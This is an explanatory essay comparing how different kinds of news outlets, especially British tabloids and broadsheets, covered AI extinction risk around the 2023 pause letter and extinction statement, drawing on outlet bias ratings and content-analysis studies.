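# How elite, tabloid, trade, business and partisan news outlets differ in covering catastrophic AI risk

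## The kinds of outlet and what is compared

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Many studies call the risk of extinction "existential risk". News outlets differ in how often they report these possibilities, how alarmed they sound and what they take the danger to be.

Two documents brought extinction risk into general news in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the pause letter, which asked AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, among others, signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear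 war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it alongside leading researchers, so even newspapers with no interest in AI theory could report that people building the technology were warning it might kill everyone.

Comparing how outlets handled that story requires sorting them into types first, which is difficult.

### Five overlapping kinds

Quality newspapers, called broadsheets in Britain, aim at educated or elite readers. They include *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian*. Tabloids, such as the *Daily Star*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Daily Mail*, are mass-market papers and sites with short, emotive, headline-led stories. The technology press includes *Wired*, *The Verge* and *TechCrunch*, while business media, such as *Forbes*, *Fortune* and CNBC, write for investors and managers. Partisan outlets consistently favour one political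 side in their news or commentary. The *Daily Caller* and *RedState* favour the American right, and *The Daily Beast* favours the left. The political television channels Fox News and MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) also count as partisan.

These categories can overlap. "Tabloid" describes a style and a readership, "technology press" a subject, and "partisan outlet" a politics, so one outlet can be all three. The *Daily Mail* is a tabloid, and the *Daily Mail* page from AllSides, an American company that labels outlets from left to right, rates it Lean Right. The *Daily Mirror* is also a tabloid, but the *Daily Mirror* (2016) entry on the rating website Media Bias/Fact Check, updated in November 2026, places it left of centre for its Labour sympathies and criticises its sensationalism. Mashable covers technology, lifestyle and entertainment, and Media Bias/Fact Check's *Mashable* entry labels it Left.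 Fox Business is business media, but it is also part of Fox News Media, which grew from the cable channel that Rupert Murdoch and Roger Ailes founded in 1996, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Fox News* entry.

The overlap matters because most comparisons change several things at once. If Fox Business ran more stories about human extinction than Mashable, the reason could be politics. It could also be subject, since one covers markets and the other covers gadgets and internet culture, or readers, since an investor may care more than someone choosing a phone about whether regulators will act on extinction warnings. Averages over groups of outlets have the same problem. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied coverage of AI risks in general, and in its American sample Mashable was the largest member of the "Left" group, while *Forbes*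 and *Fortune* were the largest in the "Right-Center" group. A fairer test would compare outlets of the same kind with different politics, such as the *Mail* and the *Mirror*.

*Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) used a language model to assign newspaper articles to 17 broad topics, and found that differences between topics accounted for only 9.2% of the variation in political slant. This suggests that subject matters less than one might fear, but the result may not apply to coverage of AI risk. The paper measured left-right slant rather than interest in AI risk, and its topics are so broad that a phone review and a warning about human extinction could both fall under "science and technology".

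### How an outlet gets its label

Studies of partisan coverage mostly take their left-to-right labels for outlets from a rating body such as AllSides, which has labelled more than 2,400 sources. It uses five labels (Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right, Right) and a scale from −6 to +6, with Center covering scores within one point of zero. AllSides relies mainly on two methods. In a blind survey, members of the public rate headlines and articles with the branding removed, and the company averages the results across political groups. In an editorial review, six to nine reviewers from the left, centre and right look through an outlet's homepage, headlines and articles, and each gives it a score. AllSides (2026) has since added a quicker version in which six reviewers rate 15 headlines and 7 articles, picked at random. Some outlets have had only an independent review, which is one reviewer's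 general conclusion. The company publishes a confidence level beside every rating, and researchers who use the labels would do well to include it.

According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, reviewers read at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories and score the outlet from −10 to +10 on its economic ideology (35% of the total), its stance on social values (35%), the balance of its straight news (15%) and its editorials (15%). In the site's worked example, an outlet scores −2.5, −7.5, −5 and 0, which comes to about −4.25 and earns the label Left-Center. Because the two ideological scores make up 70% of the total, an outlet with −7.5 on both and zero on the other two would get −5.25 and fall in the Left band, even though reviewers had found its news reporting perfectly balanced. None of the four scores concerns technology. The site also warns that its scale fits American politics best,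 which is a limitation when rating British tabloids. It describes its ratings as human assessments and doesn't claim they are perfectly objective.

The two bodies usually agree about which side an outlet is on and less often about how far over it sits.

| Outlet | Kind | AllSides (−6 to +6) | Media Bias/Fact Check (−10 to +10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Daily Mail* | Tabloid | Lean Right (1.48) | Right |
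| Mashable | Technology press | Left (−4.00) | Left (−5.7) |
| *Wired* | Technology press | Left (−4.07) | Left-Center (early 2025) |
| Fox Business | Business media | Lean Right (2.74) | Right-Center (4.0) |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | Business media, quality newspaper | News: Center; opinion: Lean Right | Right-Center (4.2) |

### What a single label hides

An outlet's political bias rating may be based on stories about subjects other than AI, and *Wired* is the clearest example. According to AllSides' *WIRED* page, a blind survey in December 2024 rated the magazine −0.31, close to the centre. In January 2025 a three-person panel read its political stories and rated it −3.0. In February a six-person panel rated it −4.07 after reading articles that were heavily about DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting office in the Trump administration. AllSides moved *Wired* from Center to Lean Left and then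 to Left within about two months. The panels may well have been right about the magazine's politics, but a researcher who classifies *Wired*'s AI coverage as "Left" is relying on a rating based heavily on stories about federal budget cuts.

The evidence for Mashable's label is weaker. Media Bias/Fact Check cites articles mocking Donald Trump and one about alleged anti-conservative bias at Facebook, but it describes the site as mostly covering other subjects. AllSides bases its Mashable rating only on an independent review and gives the rating its lowest confidence grade.

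Ratings can also give news and opinion a single score. Media Bias/Fact Check rates the *Wall Street Journal* Right-Center by combining low-bias reporting with a strongly right-wing editorial page, so the label fits neither very well. AllSides rates the two separately, which is better, but it had difficulty with the opinion pages. AllSides (2025) reported that 543 survey respondents placed them at Lean Left on average and that its own panel then placed them at Lean Right, the rating it kept. Television is another gap, because AllSides' *Fox News Digital* rating covers only the website and does not measure what viewers hear in the evening.

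A tabloid's politics are hard to separate from its style. All six AllSides reviewers who read the *Daily Mail* in September 2025 agreed that sensationalism was its defining bias, but those on the right thought it a matter of style, while those on the left thought it more often served the right. An earlier blind survey had rated the paper 3.73, well within the Right range. Ad Fontes Media's *Why is Daily Mail where it is on the Media Bias Chart?* puts it in the "middle or balanced" band, though individual articles range from left-leaning to hyper-partisan right. This makes the paper's extinction stories hard to interpret, because a headline about killer robots might reflect conservative suspicion of Silicon Valley or might just be how the *Mail* writes about everything.

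*Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that roughly 65% of the variance in articles' slant lies within outlets, so a single label for each outlet misses it. Expert raters scored several thousand articles from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing). A language model trained on those scores then rated about a million hard-news articles published in 2019 by the 100 most visited American outlets. Opinion pieces were much more slanted than news, and stories on gender or gun rights were more slanted than stories on trade or natural disasters. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) criticises AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check because one label per publisher cannot show variation by topic, event or type of article.

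The labels still have some value. When Braghieri and colleagues averaged their article scores for each outlet, the averages correlated at 0.89 with an established measure of outlet slant, so the two methods put outlets in much the same order. An older study, which the University of Michigan summarised, gives some reason to doubt that an outlet's general politics carries over to its AI stories. It found that, apart from political scandals, major American outlets chose similar stories and presented them in much the same way. AI has become more political since then, so the result may no longer hold.

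In Columbia Journalism Review's *Bias Busters* (2025), Henry Brechter, the editor in chief of the ratings company AllSides, said its system was "too confined to the left/right binary". The article also reports that AllSides now earns most of its revenue from client services, and that its clients include *Newsweek*, the Associated Press and the owner of *Business Insider*. The company therefore sells services to the industry it rates, though this does not prove favouritism.

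### Volume, tone and frame

Coverage can be compared by volume, tone and frame. Volume is how many items an outlet publishes on a subject, as a count or as a share of a stated total. Tone is how positive or negative the wording is. A frame is the angle a story takes on what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) makes similar distinctions for political bias. It treats the choice of issues, favourable or unfavourable wording, and the interpretation of the same facts as separate forms of bias, which arise at different stages of news production.

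Outlets can rank differently depending on whether a study counts their stories about extinction or measures those stories as a share of their AI coverage. Suppose a large business site publishes 1,000 stories about AI in a year, 10 of them about extinction, while a small political magazine publishes 50, 5 of them about extinction. The business site has published twice as many stories about extinction, but they make up 1% of its AI coverage, compared with 10% of the magazine's. A study that reports only one of these measures can make either outlet look like the alarmist, depending on which measure it uses.

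The two outlets may also differ in wording. The business site's ten stories might be calm accounts of what executives told a Senate committee, while the magazine's five are furious at the executives for inventing a doomsday to distract people from discrimination and lost jobs. The magazine has the higher share and the darker tone, but its frame is corporate deceit and it doesn't believe in the danger.

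Automated measures of tone are prone to this mistake. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* describes a typical one, used in research by Angela Yi, Shreyans Goenka and Mario Pandelaere. They subtracted the percentage of negative emotion words in each article from the percentage of positive ones and put the result on a scale from 0 to 100. Such a program can detect anger and fear, but it can't identify what the writer is afraid of.

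### Extinction risk, AI risk and attitudes to AI

Few studies isolate extinction risk, and many cover all AI news. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60% of articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a review of 30 studies that found largely positive evaluations of the technology. It also cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented an "AI panic" in journalism that gives prominence to extinction claims. These findings can all be true, because alarmed stories about extinction may be too small a share of AI news to change the average much.

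Outlets can also be compared by their attitude to AI. Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere scored the emotion in more than 7,500 articles from May 2019 to May 2021 and found liberal-leaning outlets more negative about AI than conservative-leaning ones. They traced the gap to worry that AI magnifies racial, gender and income disparities. The articles all predate the pause letter, and the result is not evidence that liberal outlets were more worried about extinction. The political grouping is also open to question, since the researchers took their labels from AllSides and counted *The Wall Street Journal* as conservative, while AllSides now lists the paper's news pages as Center.

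Studies of AI risks in general come closer to measuring coverage of catastrophic risk, but their categories can split it into pieces. Allaham and colleagues sorted the harms they found in news stories into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of AI dangers. The domain "AI system safety, failures and limitations" includes both AI systems that pursue their own goals against human interests and systems that are merely unreliable. Using AI to build a weapon of mass destruction falls under "malicious actors and misuse", along with scams and plagiarism. Loss of human autonomy falls under "human-computer interaction", along with over-reliance on chatbots. The researchers reported percentages only by domain, not by subdivision, so no single figure measures coverage of catastrophic risk, and a rise in the safety domain could come entirely from stories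 about faulty chatbots.

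## Extinction risk in quality newspapers

Leading American newspapers hardly mentioned extinction risk in the year before ChatGPT's release. The topic became prominent in quality papers in 2023, often through people they quoted or invited to write, but it has probably stayed a small part of their AI coverage.

The closest estimates of how often quality newspapers raise extinction risk come from samples that also include other outlets. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risk in 9.0% of European and 6.7% of North American articles about the harms of AI. "Societal risks" appeared in 50.9% of the North American articles. AI is also a minor subject in general newspapers. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* puts articles about AI at 0.9% of what *The New York Times* publishes. Even if one in ten of those raised extinction,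 they would make up less than one in a thousand *Times* articles.

Allaham and colleagues' sample of news about AI risks in general included 803 articles from *The Guardian*, 503 from *The Washington Post* and 366 from *The New York Times*. These counts don't show how much each newspaper covered extinction risk, because any number of the articles could be about other risks, such as biased hiring software.

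### Before ChatGPT

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes Fast and Horvitz's older study of 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, which found that worry about losing control of AI was already growing, along with hope for benefits such as better healthcare.

Quality newspapers still rarely mentioned extinction risk in 2022. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles with AI in the title or first paragraph that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, and their agreement was generally high. Only "a few articles" mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and just five mentioned mass unemployment. Over half (53%) discussed AI's shortcomings, so the typical complaint was that the technology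 didn't work well. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and articles that used them tended to criticise them as hype.

The coding scheme also had a category for "unforeseen risk, or run-away train", which applied to 9% of articles. This category is closer to loss of control, but it could include many risks that would not kill anyone.

The three papers differed in how negative they were about AI overall. Costs outweighed benefits in 50% of the *Post*'s articles, 43% of the *Times*'s and 27% of the *Journal*'s. The *Post* also printed more statements about extreme harm, including the columnist Christine Emba's remark in June 2022 that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern". Two days later it ran a piece by the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who told scientists to stop claiming to build "über-intelligence".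 Both pieces were commentary, which Vicsek and colleagues counted together with news, so the *Post*'s columnists may account for some of its negative coverage.

Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. The extinction statement upset this pattern in 2023, because executives who would normally have been optimistic were now giving the warning. Vicsek and colleagues think coverage after ChatGPT amplified such "doomsday hype", though their detailed sample ends too early to test this.

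### A technology that nobody can stop

João Magalhães and Rik Smit analysed how *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* discussed AI between June 2020 and September 2023, a period that includes both the pause letter and the extinction statement. They studied AI news as a whole. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of the research, they found fascination with systems like ChatGPT but little support for the common charge that journalists simply hype AI.

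Magalhães and Smit instead found a discourse of "open-ended technological inevitability". The newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over the outcome. The researchers compare this to a drama in which journalists are also actors. All three newspapers commonly likened AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, which the researchers read as an expression of existential fear. The university's summary gives no count of these comparisons, and some may only echo the wording of the extinction statement.

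A newspaper can report that AI might kill everyone and still write as though nobody could decline to build it, which leaves readers with no way to respond to the danger. The pause letter, by contrast, rested on the assumption that laboratories could stop. Dodds and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Hype in Journalism* that talk of inevitability closes off the question of whether such futures should arrive at all. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* adds that people use such talk to argue for preparing for speculative AI developments as well as for adopting today's products. Someone who urges governments to prepare for superintelligence may therefore be relying on the same premise as someone selling current AI software.

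Magalhães told the University of Manchester that journalists had "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech" by presenting AI as inevitable, and should have given more space to people calling for radical resistance. He concedes that the companies have the power to push AI into people's lives. A reporter who writes that AI development is unlikely to stop may be right, so the criticism is strongest against papers that leave out the people trying to stop it.

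In another study of *Folha*, *Cobertura jornalística sobre Inteligência Artificial*, Essenfelder and Ranieri (2026) read 104 news items from the paper and its rival *O Globo* and judged the coverage superficial, with little diversity of opinion. That is hard to reconcile with a lively struggle among governments, companies, experts and citizens. Perhaps many actors appear in the stories but few of them disagree about anything important.

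### The AI anxiety index

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, tried to measure "AI anxiety" in headlines, their term for the unease that newspapers convey when they portray AI as a kind of alien, opaque and independent of the people who make it. They collected 1,682 headlines from June 2022 to May 2023, six months either side of ChatGPT's launch. They used one national and one regional newspaper from each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany.

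They built the index as follows:

1. Language software picked out headlines in which AI was the one doing something, and the researchers sorted the verbs into human and non-human actions.
2. Other tools counted question marks, exclamation marks, pronouns, references to the future or to uncertainty, and named people, places and organisations. They also scored how easy each headline was to read.
3. The language model GPT-4o answered four yes-or-no questions about each headline. Did it present AI as something that could dehumanise people, escape human control, make humans obsolete, or be dangerous because of uses such as discrimination, killing, disinformation or theft?
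4. The researchers dropped five variables that fitted badly with the others and put the remaining nine on a common scale.
5. Principal component analysis, a technique for condensing many measures into a few, reduced the nine to three scores. The researchers added these together and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 10.

The *Manchester Evening News* had the highest score, followed by *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*. *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, *Le Monde* and the Galician regional *La Voz de Galicia* had the lowest scores. Across all ten papers, the index rose by 10.59% after ChatGPT's release, but the scores of the national and regional papers moved in opposite directions.

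| Newspaper | Reach | Growth in AI headlines after ChatGPT | Change in anxiety index |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Guardian* | National | 4.93 times | −6.23% |
| *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* | National | 2.33 times | −19.66% |
| *San Francisco Chronicle* | Regional | 10.70 times | +49.53% |
| *Münchner Merkur* | Regional | 37.6 times | +19.48% |
| *Manchester Evening News* | Regional | 27 times | +16.17% |
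| *La Voz de Galicia* | Regional | 1.97 times | +59.41% |
| All five national papers | National | 5.42 times | −6.82% |
| All five regional papers | Regional | 4.73 times | +61.41% |

The 61% jump in the regional average is weaker evidence than it seems that the big national papers stayed restrained, because it probably reflects a change in which regional papers supplied the headlines. The jump is larger than the rise at any of the four regional papers in the table, and the fifth, *Ouest-France*, published very few headlines. The study's growth figures imply that *La Voz de Galicia*, the calmest of the ten papers, supplied about three-quarters of the regional headlines before ChatGPT and about a third afterwards. That shift would have raised the regional average even if no paper had changed its style.

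Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newspapers that suddenly began covering AI lacked the expertise to cover it calmly. *The New York Times* doesn't fit this explanation, because its anxiety score fell even though its AI headlines increased by a factor of 10.69. The *San Francisco Chronicle* had almost exactly the same increase in headlines, and its anxiety score rose by half.

The index is a poor guide to extinction coverage. A headline like "Will ChatGPT write your wedding speech?" scores for the question mark, the future tense, the pronoun and the machine doing a human job. "Hinton and Bengio warn of extinction from AI" loses points for naming two people, because the researchers treat concrete names as a sign of calm. None of the four questions to GPT-4o mentions extinction, and the answers feed a single variable, so a headline about deepfake fraud can count the same as one about machines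 escaping control. Among the national papers, only pronouns, readability and talk of the future or uncertainty increased, so by elimination the variable for negative scenarios fell. But that variable is an average across headlines, and these papers published more than five times as many headlines as before, so they could easily have run a larger number of frightening ones.

The timing is also odd, because the index began to decline for both national and regional papers in March 2023, the month the pause letter appeared. The data end on 31 May, a day after the extinction statement.

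Sanguinetti and Palomo's concept also assumes that the "alien" picture of AI is a misrepresentation. Their example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that AI might destroy civilisation, which someone who shares his fear would call accurate. So a low score means that a newspaper avoided this way of talking about AI, and whether that counts as sobriety depends on whether the danger is real.

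One of the paper's peer reviewers asked why headlines alone were enough. Sanguinetti and Palomo replied that headlines are valuable for studying misrepresentation because they are partial and sometimes misleading. That is a reasonable defence for a study of clickbait but a much weaker one for a study of extinction coverage, because an article can rebut the terrifying prediction quoted in its headline. Another reviewer asked how GPT-4o's answers had been checked. Sanguinetti and Palomo had compared them with the output of several sentiment tools and hand-coded only the headlines on which the methods disagreed, so they would have missed any mistake that all the methods shared.

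More widely read free sites seem to have moved towards alarm over the same twelve months. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, excluding *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* because of their paywalls. The share of language about warnings tripled after ChatGPT's release. In samples of sentences about danger, the share describing broad or unspecified threats from AI rose from 13% to 28% by one annotator's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. These figures concern AI dangers in general. Comparing them with the national papers' falling anxiety scores does not establish that elite papers are calmer, because Ryazanov and colleagues analysed sentences while the anxiety study analysed headlines, and *The Guardian* is in both samples.

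### TIME and "The End of Humanity"

*TIME* is a magazine, but it aims at much the same educated readers as a quality newspaper, and its June 2023 cover shows that such outlets are not always sober. The headline was "The End of Humanity", with the A and the I of the last word brightly highlighted, which is about as sensational as a tabloid cover could be.

*TIME*'s cover is partly defensible. The extinction statement had just appeared, and an editor who took it seriously could not summarise it mildly. A cover is also a poor guide to how carefully the magazine's writers weighed the evidence.

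Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, collects other cases like the cover. *The Guardian* headed a piece on worst-case scenarios with a line from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades: "Everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second." The *Financial Times* published an essay by the investor Ian Hogarth, who wrote that "God-like AI" could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Both newspapers gave prominence to an outsider's warning. In this way, a newspaper can feature extinction risk at the top of its website even while its own reporters write about it with restraint.

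Articles about extinction risk have drawn many readers. Hogarth said his essay was the most read story on the *Financial Times* site on the day it appeared. *The Guardian*'s Steve Rose said the worst-case piece had drawn five times as many readers as its best-case counterpart. Both remarks concern single articles, and neither shows that editors chose the subject for the traffic. Ryan Heath, then at the news site Axios, gave Weiss-Blatt a reason other than traffic for negative stories, saying that congratulating a company on its AI holds nobody to account.

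The same papers also printed the opposing case. In October 2023 *The Guardian* reported an expert's view that doomsday warnings distract from the danger AI already poses, in an article cited in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). *TIME*'s cover shows that elite outlets, though usually sober, become less so when the story is big enough, but it does not make their coverage alarmist as a whole.

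### The movements behind the warnings

Weiss-Blatt also complains that news outlets print warnings of catastrophe without telling readers where the warnings come from. She traces them to two overlapping movements. The rationality movement, which grew up around the online forum LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writings, tries to improve how people reason and plan for the long term. Effective altruism directs charity and policy according to utilitarian ethics. Many of its members concluded that even a small chance of AI wiping out humanity deserves a great deal of money and attention now.

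Weiss-Blatt attributes the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI to three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, and complains that news stories rarely mention them. Her best example is the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and received more than half a billion dollars through a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. A reader who sees it described only as a nonprofit will probably picture something smaller. She wants reporters to ask who is giving the warning, what framework shaped it and who pays for the work.

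She concedes that the movements' ideas are full of jargon and hard to explain in a news story, and that some leading AI journalists do write about them. She is not asking anyone to denounce every warning. Her essay also includes a counterexample from an elite paper. In 2016 Jennifer Kahn of *The New York Times Magazine* attended a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality, one of the rationality movement's main organisations. But a feature about a movement doesn't help someone who reads a short news item about extinction seven years later.

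The complaint is fair as far as it goes, but it rests on examples and interviews, which can't show how often quality papers leave the background out. Horvathova's master's thesis at the London School of Economics took up a similar question by analysing British articles on existential risk to identify their key proponents and the perspectives they push aside.

Knowing who funds a warning helps readers judge the messenger, but it doesn't show whether the warning is true. A short article that covers donors may have no room left for the argument itself. Donors also can't fully explain the extinction statement, since some signatories' companies stood to lose from strict regulation. Weiss-Blatt would answer by citing a 2024 claim by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that the site's ideas had clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, executives'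 warnings are less independent than they look, and papers have more reason to mention the connection. But it is also harder to describe the warnings as the work of an outside lobby if industry leaders share the belief.

Disclosure would also have to apply to every source. Studies of all AI news mostly suggest that positive coverage outweighs negative. Sanguinetti and Palomo, for example, found more positive than negative headlines both before and after ChatGPT. Weiss-Blatt believes dystopian depictions of AI have far outweighed utopian ones, and she may be right about the stories people remember. Nielsen acknowledges plenty of sensationalist coverage of killer robots and existential risk, but he thinks the larger problem is that journalists take the industry's claims at face value. In the 2018 British study he cites, 33% of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as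 from universities. If reporters asked every source who pays for their work, they would have to add a disclosure to stories about product launches far more often than to stories about extinction warnings.

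## British tabloids and broadsheets compared

The evidence that British tabloids are more apocalyptic about AI than broadsheets is weak. Britain offers the best test of this common belief because its national newspapers divide into tabloids and broadsheets more clearly than papers in most countries. In a study of headlines from early 2023, the *Daily Star* had the largest share of warnings about AI, but *The Times* was close behind and the *Daily Mail* had the smallest. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, broadsheets published more than twice as many articles mentioning extinction risk as national tabloids did.

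### The press before ChatGPT

Nielsen co-wrote the study he cites on the dominance of industry sources, *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018). It analysed 760 articles on all kinds of AI news, published over eight months by six mainstream British outlets. Most of the coverage was closer to advertising than to warnings of catastrophe. The products in the stories ranged from running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, were six times as common as government ones.

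Elon Musk came up in 12% of the articles. He had been calling AI humanity's biggest existential threat for years, so some of these articles were probably reporting his warnings, but others may have mentioned him because of his companies.

Brennen and colleagues also compared the outlets by politics. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics, including discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. This comparison doesn't separate tabloids from broadsheets, because a right-leaning group can include both the *Daily Mail*, a tabloid, and *The Daily Telegraph*, a broadsheet.

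### Warnings in the headlines

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 headlines from 1 January to 30 May 2023. They searched the Lexis news database for terms such as "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "artificial intelligence", and kept only articles that had one of the terms in the headline and were clearly about AI. They merged each paper with its Sunday and online editions and grouped titles with fewer than 20 articles as "other". They then grouped headlines with a shared meaning and refined the groups into six themes.

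The most common theme was "impending danger", with 248 headlines (37%). Another 173 (26%) explained what AI is or described a new product. Helpful uses were the theme of 89 (13%), so warnings outnumbered them by almost three to one. Another 77 were about AI's mistakes or misuse, 28 about journalists' experiments with chatbots, and 24 about jokes. The remaining 32 fitted no theme.

"Impending danger" is much broader than extinction risk. Roe and Perkins's examples include a *Daily Mail* headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk and one from the broadsheet *The Independent* in which Musk warns of "annihilation".

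| Newspaper | Kind | Headlines | Impending danger | Helpful uses | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Daily Star* | Tabloid | 42 | 50% | 19% | 10% |
| *Daily Mail* | Tabloid | 33 | 27% | 15% | 30% |
| *The Times* | Broadsheet | 109 | 47% | 15% | 19% |
| *The Daily Telegraph* | Broadsheet | 132 | 34% | 14% | 26% |
| *The Independent* | Broadsheet | 166 | 33% | 9% | 33% |
| *The Guardian* | Broadsheet | 97 | 32% | 5% | 37% |
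| Other | Mixed | 92 | 40% | 23% | 15% |

Roe and Perkins compared these papers by politics and found few differences. They did not compare tabloids with broadsheets, but their counts make it possible to do so. The *Star* and the *Mail* together had warnings in 30 of 75 headlines (40%), against 181 of 504 (36%) for the four broadsheets. With so few tabloid headlines, the four-point gap could easily be chance. The differences within each group are much larger. The *Star*'s share of warnings was almost twice the *Mail*'s, and *The Times*'s was nearly 50% higher than *The Guardian*'s.

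The two tabloids also had a larger share of headlines about helpful uses (17% against 11%) and a smaller share that simply explained something (19% against 29%). These gaps could also be due to chance, but they may mean that tabloid coverage of AI is more excited, both when it is positive and when it is negative. The *Star* quoted an expert who thought AI would bring a four-day week, and the *Mail* praised an AI doctor for being kinder than a GP.

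The evidence on tabloids is limited. *The Sun* had too few qualifying headlines for its own category, so Roe and Perkins grouped it under "other" with regional papers such as the *Grimsby Telegraph*. They give the *Mail*'s total as 31 headlines in one place and 33 in another, and none of its headlines came from January.

The sorting also has at least one visible error. According to the counts, *The Times* had no headlines about AI's mistakes or misuse, yet Roe and Perkins quote a *Times* headline about a chatbot failing a French philosophy exam as an example of that theme. If other *Times* headlines about failures were counted as warnings, its 47% figure for warnings is too high.

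A bigger limitation is that collection stopped on the day the extinction statement appeared, so the sample excludes the reports that newspapers printed the next morning. Roe and Perkins therefore captured the rise from 38 headlines in January to 195 in May, but missed most of the coverage of the year's biggest extinction story.

They present their result as a continuation of the sensationalism of 2018, and say Brennen and colleagues argued that British media dwelt on existential threats instead of more urgent dangers. This is a surprising use of that study, whose main finding was that news outlets amplify the industry's claims about AI's value. The two studies also cannot show whether alarm grew between 2018 and 2023, because they used different outlets and one analysed articles while the other analysed headlines.

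### Counting articles about extinction

Horváthová's (2025) London School of Economics thesis, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, examines British coverage of existential risk from AI. She searched a news database for articles published between 30 November 2022 and 30 May 2023 that contained both a phrase such as "artificial intelligence" and a term such as "extinction", "existential risk", "doomsday" or "superintelligence". She found 423, discarded those that matched by accident and kept 196 from 33 newspapers. Her definition of existential risk also includes machines seizing control and autonomous weapons, so some of the articles may not be about human extinction.

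The *Daily Mail* published the most articles, with 32. *The Independent* had 31, *The Guardian* 30, *The Times* 19, *The Daily Telegraph* 14 and the *Financial Times* 12. Among the other tabloids, *The Sun* had nine and the *Daily Star* five, while the *Daily Mirror*, *Daily Express* and *Metro* had one each. In total, the six national tabloids published 49 articles and the six national broadsheets 112, counting the *i* (six articles) as a broadsheet. The *Mail* published almost two-thirds of the tabloid articles, so its record is a poor guide to tabloids as a group.

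Horváthová doesn't report how many AI stories each paper published altogether, so these counts can't be converted into shares.

The *Mail* figure also casts doubt on the headline study. Horváthová found about as many *Mail* articles mentioning extinction risk as Roe and Perkins found *Mail* headlines about AI of any kind, in periods that differ by only a month. She searched whole articles, which explains part of the difference, but the headline sample probably missed much of the *Mail*'s AI coverage.

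Her own search may also have missed tabloid stories, because it included academic terms such as "existential risk" and "unaligned" but not "AI" on its own. A short tabloid item about how AI could "wipe out" humanity would not match unless it also used one of the listed terms. The *Star* had 21 alarming headlines in Roe and Perkins's sample but only five articles in Horváthová's. Most of its alarm may have been about jobs and crime, or it may have warned of extinction in plainer words that were not among the search terms.

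Most of the 196 articles mentioned extinction only in passing, and some criticised the idea. The *Mail*'s 32 articles may therefore include some that did not predict extinction.

### War in the broadsheets, crime in the tabloids

*Lingvokulturnaya spetsifika reprezentatsii iskusstvennogo intellekta v angloyazychnom mediadiskurse* (2023), by the Russian linguist Kochetova, is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of paper. It covers 475 articles about AI from *The Guardian*, *The Observer* and *The Independent*, and 488 from the *Mail*, *Mirror*, *Express*, *Star* and *Sun*. Kochetova used software to sort the words into fields of meaning, such as "knowledge" or "crime", and looked for fields that were unusually common compared with a general collection of British writing from 2006.

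Words about safety and danger stood out almost equally in the broadsheets and the tabloids, scoring 6.29 and 6.30 on a scale where each extra point means a doubling in relative frequency. They appeared in half of the broadsheet articles and 43% of the tabloid ones. Article length may explain that gap, since the broadsheet articles averaged 1,159 words and the tabloid ones 656, and a longer article has more chances to include such a word.

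The two kinds of paper differed more in which dangers they described. Warfare, competition and robots stood out only in the broadsheets, although robots are supposedly a tabloid obsession. Crime, games and medical treatment stood out only in the tabloids. Kochetova concludes that broadsheets warn about collective safety and tabloids about individual safety. One of her tabloid examples is a *Mail* article about scammers using ChatGPT to write perfect emails. If she is right, human extinction, a collective danger, is a more natural subject for *The Guardian* than for *The Sun*.

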